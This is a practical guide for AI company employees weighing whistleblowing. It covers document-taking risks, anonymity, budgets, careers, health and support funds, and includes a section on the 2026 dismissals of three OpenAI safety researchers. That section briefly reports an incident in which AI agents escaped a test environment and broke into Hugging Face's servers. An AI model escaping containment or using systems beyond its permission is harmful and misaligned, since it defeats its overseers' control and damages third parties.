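Taking company documents can weaken a good legal case. Christine McKennon, a secretary at a Nashville newspaper publisher, copied confidential financial papers as insurance because she feared losing her job over her age. The company dismissed her and learned about the copies only after she sued. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court let her claim continue but limited what employees can recover when the employer discovers misconduct for which it would have fired them anyway. They should generally not get the job back, and back pay should normally stop on the day of the discovery. The employer may also sue over the documents. Immunity for giving a trade secret to a government official does not cover breaking into a system to get it.

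When a whistleblower takes documents, judges look at what the person took, how they got it, whom they gave it to and whether they needed all of it. Some whistleblowers, such as Haugen, have taken documents without serious legal consequences, but her experience is a poor guide to how a court would treat someone else.

A lawyer will often advise an employee to keep their own documents, such as contracts, pay and equity records, and performance reviews that staff may lawfully hold. A dated private account of events is also useful. It should record who said what, when the employee raised the concern, and how managers answered, without reproducing confidential text. Rather than copy a test report, an employee can often tell the lawyer its title and where the company keeps it, because investigators and courts can order a company to produce documents.

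Deleting records is also risky, because once a dispute is likely, people may have a legal duty to preserve messages about it, including private ones. Béjar's side had to fight a dispute over deleted Signal messages, which it won.

### Named, anonymous or joint

Ozoma has said that being public protected her. This makes legal sense, because someone who claims retaliation must show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report. A named whistleblower can usually prove this easily, but an anonymous one who loses their job in a "reorganisation" may struggle to, as the dispute over the two pseudonymous Meta researchers shows. However, Ozoma had already left Pinterest when she spoke, so she could no longer lose that job by going public.

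The Signals Network is more cautious, warning that anonymity lowers the risk but can fail. An insider who chooses it should therefore have legal advice and a record of internal complaints ready in case their name comes out. Anonymity can also be partial. A whistleblower can be known to their lawyer but not to the authority, and the SEC lets people who report this way stay eligible for awards. SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but it offers little anonymity when only three people could have raised the concern.

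Joint disclosure gives each person witnesses and makes it harder for a company to dismiss the complaint as one employee's grudge. But a safety researcher, a contractor and a sales manager who sign the same letter to California's attorney general might have three different levels of legal protection, and one person's careless detail can identify the others. Their conversations with one another are not normally privileged, so each should get legal advice before the group starts drafting.

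### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people, whom the press identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

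OpenAI told AFP that the three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to AFP's report, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. AP reported that on 9 October the company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

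The three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
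- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to a news site that had written about a new OpenAI model.

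More detail emerged later that month. OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert over Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are a common privacy choice and prove nothing about what the chats contained, but they may leave both sides without a full record.

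Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and that they followed the norms as they then stood. A lawyer advising someone in this position beforehand would have started with written permission. An employee whose job involves talking to outsiders under unsettled rules has good reason to get a document stating which organisation they may talk to, what information they may share and whose approval they have. In a later dispute, that would help far more than a shared understanding with senior colleagues.

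Legally, who receives the report is probably a bigger problem than who makes it. Korbak and Balesni, and perhaps Wang, had the kind of job that SB 53 covers. But METR and Redwood are private organisations, and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists such groups as protected recipients. Trade secret immunity requires disclosure to a lawyer or an official, and the proposed federal act would not cover disclosures to watchdog groups either. The remaining option is the common law, under which a court can find that a dismissal violated a clear public policy, but LawAI notes that even lawyers find it difficult to predict when such a claim will succeed.

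Two other arguments may matter more. If OpenAI had authorised the conversations, the researchers would have broken no rule and would not need a whistleblower law to justify them. They may also have raised concerns with their own managers, who are protected recipients under both California laws. A complaint about a breach of the law made since early July could trigger the 90-day presumption of retaliation, which OpenAI could try to rebut with evidence of the misconduct it alleges. The letter of 8 October can't trigger the presumption because the researchers sent it after the dismissals.

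On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked for answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that the lawmakers want to know what the three shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence.

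## Planning for money, work and health, and who can help

Even a good retaliation claim can take years to produce any money. The US government's audit office, GAO, in *Whistleblowers* (2025), surveyed 21 employees of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who had settled such claims, and nine had waited between two and six years. One said the department dragged out the talks until their unemployment benefits had expired, and added, "I had no choice but to accept their offer". Savings pay the bills and can also improve a settlement, because someone who can afford to wait can turn down a poor offer.

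### A worked budget

The illustrative budget below is for a household that spends $8,000 a month and lives on the insider's pay. In the shorter scenario, the insider earns nothing for a year. In the longer one, they take four years to find a comparable job, as Yaël Eisenstat did, and consulting covers half the household's spending in the meantime. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* gives a common range of $20,000 to $200,000 for legal fees in a retaliation case.

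| | One year, no income | Four years, consulting covers half |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs to pay from savings | $96,000 | $192,000 |
| Total with $20,000 of legal fees | $116,000 | $212,000 |
| Total with $200,000 of legal fees | $296,000 | $392,000 |

The consulting income is the least certain assumption. Arturo Béjar advertised for clients and got none, and without any consulting the four years would cost $384,000 before legal fees. Readers can enter their own figures in the budget template in The Signals Network's *US Tech Workers Handbook*. They should count only money they can spend, which excludes vested shares in a private company until the holder can sell them. Tax will take part of the proceeds.

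The range for legal fees is poorly supported. AIWI links it to Fedweek's *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling*, which quotes one VA employee who spent $20,000 on lawyers and lost their home. The article doesn't mention $200,000. It summarises GAO's survey, in which another person reported $40,000 in fees and a third said that litigation had cost three times the damages. GAO warns that its results don't generalise even to other VA whistleblowers, so they are a weak guide to what an engineer in arbitration with an AI company would pay. The $200,000 is best treated as a placeholder until a lawyer gives a written estimate, and a long case could cost more.

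Some people will pay much less because many employment lawyers work on contingency. They take a share of the winnings, normally 33–40% in the United States according to The Tech Worker Handbook's *Glossary*, and charge no fee if the client loses. The client may still owe expenses, so the engagement letter should address them. Contingency only works for clients who are claiming money. When the company brings the case, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams, there may be no winnings to share. Clients who pay by the hour can ask for a cap that the lawyer may not exceed without their written consent.

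Unvested equity belongs in a separate calculation because losing it adds to the cost of the decision but doesn't change how much cash the household needs each month. For a typical Anthropic engineer, one year's vesting is worth about $245,000 or more, enough to cover at least two and a half years of the living costs in the example.

Health insurance needs its own line in the budget, because most working Americans get it through an employer. A federal law, COBRA, usually lets people stay on their old employer's plan for 18 months after losing a job, but they may have to pay the whole premium, including the part the employer used to pay. This coverage would run out less than halfway through the four-year case. An employer can refuse COBRA coverage to someone it dismissed for "gross misconduct", which matters if the company describes the disclosure that way. A partner's plan may be cheaper,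 so it is worth comparing the two before losing the job.

Staff on work visas may lose the right to stay in the country long before they run out of money. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled staff, normally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The visa only allows work for the sponsoring employer, so they can't support themselves by consulting while they look for a new one.

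### Why rewards don't belong in the budget

Several US programmes, including the SEC's, pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the money the government recovers. A $10 million recovery would bring $1 million to $3 million, before the lawyer's share. The whistleblower gets nothing unless the government takes up the case, establishes a violation and collects the money. The SEC also pays only when its sanctions exceed $1 million.

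Many AI safety concerns don't qualify for a whistleblower award because nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects some reports about lawful conduct but offers no award for them.

Even where rewards exist, a typical one may not cover the losses. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue firms that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. They estimated the expected reward at about $140,000, which is less than the living costs in the four-year case. That figure presumably averages some large awards with many cases that paid nothing. The possibility of a reward is a reason to ask a lawyer about deadlines and filing rules, but a household can't plan to live on it.

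### The next job

The Tech Worker Handbook's *Personal Assessment* lists questions for people deciding whether to speak out, including whether they will look for another job first, whether they could commit to an effort lasting one, three or five years, and whether they would be content never to work in the same industry or a similar role again. The Handbook doesn't require a yes to every question, since a no can show them something to arrange beforehand or a loss to accept knowingly.

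Dey and colleagues provide the best available data on careers after whistleblowing. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job in about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one. About 35% changed industry straight away, and 42% were working in a different industry roughly eight years after blowing the whistle. People whose careers collapsed are less likely to keep an online profile up to date, so outcomes for whistleblowers overall are probably worse. On this evidence, it is reasonable to budget for a year without income as the middle case and to treat four years as a bad case that does occur.

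The claim that whistleblowers later earn 7–10% less probably comes from the same study. Dey and colleagues found that whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3–8.6% lower than those of similar coworkers, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. However, they inferred each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, so they would miss a large pay cut if the person didn't move. The figures also imply a starting income of about $75,000, far below an AI engineer's. The losses fell mostly on rank-and-file staff, and managers lost little.

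References are easier to arrange before a dispute than during one. A former manager who has left the company is often the safest choice, because the company no longer has power over them. An insider can ask for a reference without mentioning a disclosure. Copies of ordinary thank-you notes and public work, such as papers and talks, also help, provided the insider may lawfully keep them.

A settlement can also improve a whistleblower's employment record. Of 71 agreements that GAO examined at the VA, 39 included personnel changes, such as replacing a dismissal with a resignation, and 29 removed records of actions like a proposed firing. But ten restricted or banned the whistleblower from working for the department again. Private companies may offer different terms, but a lawyer can ask for an agreed reference and a neutral reason for leaving as well as money.

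The Handbook says that resigning looks better to future employers than being dismissed, and it advises people to look for a new job while they still have the old one, if they can do so safely. But resigning stops the salary and the vesting, can rule out unemployment benefits, and may weaken a retaliation claim, so the insider should talk to the lawyer before giving notice.

New employers will ask why the person left. The best answer is short, true and the same in every interview, such as "I raised a safety concern, we disagreed about how to handle it, and I moved on." A lawyer should check the answer against any non-disparagement terms. Hiding a dismissal on an application form is risky because the new employer may fire the person for hiding it. A named whistleblower should assume that interviewers have searched for them online and bring the subject up first.

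### Family and health

A partner who shares the mortgage should hear about the plan before the first step that could lead to losing the job, which may be an internal complaint. They need to know the budget, the likely timing and the chance of publicity. Telling them what is in the test report is unnecessary and could breach the insider's confidentiality agreement. Older children, parents and close friends can usually wait until shortly before the insider's name becomes public, but they should hear it from the insider and not from a reporter. The Handbook warns that opponents may attack a whistleblower's character and dig up past indiscretions, so it is better if the insider tells the family about any of these first.

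It also makes sense to find a therapist early, because many people in long disputes report serious distress. Someone who waits until they can't sleep will have to search while exhausted, possibly just after losing their insurance. The insider should ask whether they could keep seeing the same therapist if they had to pay out of pocket. They should also ask their lawyer about the therapist's notes, because a company can sometimes demand them if the employee later claims damages for emotional distress. People with a condition that stress makes worse should see their doctor too.

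Other whistleblowers can help in ways that a therapist can't. In The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Guides*, Mark MacGann, who leaked Uber's internal files, recommends speaking to people who have already gone public.

Disappointment can also harm a whistleblower's health. The Handbook asks people whether they would be all right if the disclosure changed nothing, and tells them that correcting wrongdoing takes years. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of the support organisation Psst.org, said in a newspaper report republished by News Express that whistleblowers struggle to remember that "the world's not gonna stop spinning overnight". After Anika Collier Navaroli testified, Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, reversed or weakened many of the policies she had cared about. She sometimes wonders whether it was worth it, and then recalls that she had only set out to tell the public the truth.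 A modest aim like this is easier to live with because the whistleblower can achieve it without the company's cooperation.

### Who can help

An insider who isn't sure whether a problem is serious can start with Third Opinion, AIWI's service for putting anonymous questions to independent experts. According to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, the insider sends a question through a secure form, without confidential details, and AIWI finds suitable experts and passes back their answers. Without naming the model or her employer, an engineer might ask how much a certain kind of test matters for a model that can write working cyberattacks. She may learn that her worry is misplaced before she takes the risk of reporting it.

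If she is still worried, AIWI refers her to lawyers. AIWI is not a law firm, and its *Contact Hub* warns that conversations about referrals are not privileged and could come out in later legal proceedings, so people should leave out the details of their concern. Because there are so few leading AI companies, a very specific question could also identify the person who asked it.

Three other organisations in the table have funds that can pay a whistleblower's costs: The Signals Network, Psst.org and LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology). AIWI last updated its guide to these funds in November 2025, so it is worth confirming the terms before applying.

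| Organisation | Who can apply | Are talks privileged? | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | Staff of AI companies | No | No grants; free expert opinions and referrals |
| The Signals Network | Individuals worldwide, in technology and several other sectors | Yes, with its lawyers | Legal costs, short-term living costs, therapy, security, relocation, career support |
| Psst.org | Current and former technology insiders worldwide | Yes, with its lawyers | Court costs, some outside lawyers' fees, living costs during proceedings, therapy, security |
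| LASST | AI insiders, including contractors, and their supporters, for US legal matters | Yes, with its lawyers | Legal costs only |
| Whistleblower Aid | People who suspect law-breaking, mainly in the US | Yes, with its lawyers | Free legal help, counselling, security and media support; help with living costs is uncertain |

A well-paid researcher may find LASST the easiest fund to use, because it doesn't ask whistleblowers to prove financial need, according to AIWI's *LASST* profile. But it prefers to pay after the client has incurred the costs, so the researcher may have to cover a lawyer's first bills. The fund may also have closed. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it "Inactive" in April 2026, while AIWI still lists it, so an insider should check with LASST before relying on it.

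A contractor with little saved would do better to try The Signals Network or Psst.org. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* explains that The Signals Network considers an applicant's assets, prefers to fund future costs, and has an application process that takes only a day or two. Applicants need a lawyer for the formal application but not for the first conversation. In *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*, the journalist Billy Perrigo describes how The Signals Network gave his source Daniel Motaung, a Facebook content moderator, independent legal advice and then psychological support after the story ran.

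Whistleblower Aid redacted Frances Haugen's documents, managed the press coverage and helped to organise her Senate hearing, The Information reported. AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* profile rules out cases with no suspected law-breaking, so Whistleblower Aid's help is harder to get for someone whose company has acted dangerously but lawfully. The profile lists the organisation's lawyers as licensed in New York, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington, DC, so a claim under California law would probably also need a local lawyer. A first message can be anonymous, but Whistleblower Aid verifies a person's identity before giving legal advice. AIWI says that Whistleblower Aid offers no financial support, but an undated copy of the organisation's website lists temporary help with rent or a mortgage.

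### How Psst.org matches reports

Many insiders know only part of a story and don't want to be the first to speak. Psst.org built an encrypted online "Safe" for them. A user describes the concern and tags it with the organisation, the department and the type of problem. They can send the report to Psst's lawyers immediately, store it privately with a date stamp, or keep it encrypted until someone else reports something similar.

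The lawyers compare the tags by hand to find matches. When two reports seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check and then contacts each person separately about their legal options. Neither learns who the other is or what they wrote unless they agree to share it. Two engineers who each know about one skipped test could discover this way that their company has a pattern of skipping tests.

So far the pool is small. Psst.org received about 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe, and had found at least one match, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, which is usually the better choice because legal deadlines keep running while a report waits for a match. Information that a user only stores privately may not be privileged either, since the privilege depends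 on the user seeking legal advice.

### Choosing a helper, and the limits of help

AIWI recommends approaching one organisation first. That way, fewer people know about the case, and the organisation can still refer the insider elsewhere or split the costs with another. For example, LASST could pay for the lawyer and a second fund for therapy. Someone who already has a lawyer should let the lawyer make contact. In an emergency, it makes sense to approach several organisations at once, as long as each knows about the others.

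Each fund chooses which cases to accept and sets the size of each grant individually, and typical amounts and acceptance rates don't appear to be public. The funds also have limited capacity. Psst.org had five employees when Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* described it, and The Signals Network handled about 40 cases in a recent year, a third of them in technology. The Signals Network also says it can't pay long-term living costs. A grant might cover a few months of the budget above, but an insider facing four years would need their own savings for most of it.

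These organisations also have reasons to want disclosures to go ahead. Psst promises people who go public that their disclosure will have "maximum impact on the world". LASST campaigns and litigates over AI risks and opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, as *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* recounts. Whistleblower Aid takes a small share of any SEC award. Their advice isn't necessarily bad as a result. Their lawyers owe their duty to the client, AIWI says people can withdraw at any point, and Psst lets users store a report and never act on it. But an organisation that exists to support disclosures may underrate the case for staying quiet, or for leaving the company without disclosing anything. An insider can ask at the first meeting how many of last year's clients decided not to disclose, and can pay an independent employment lawyer for an hour's second opinion.
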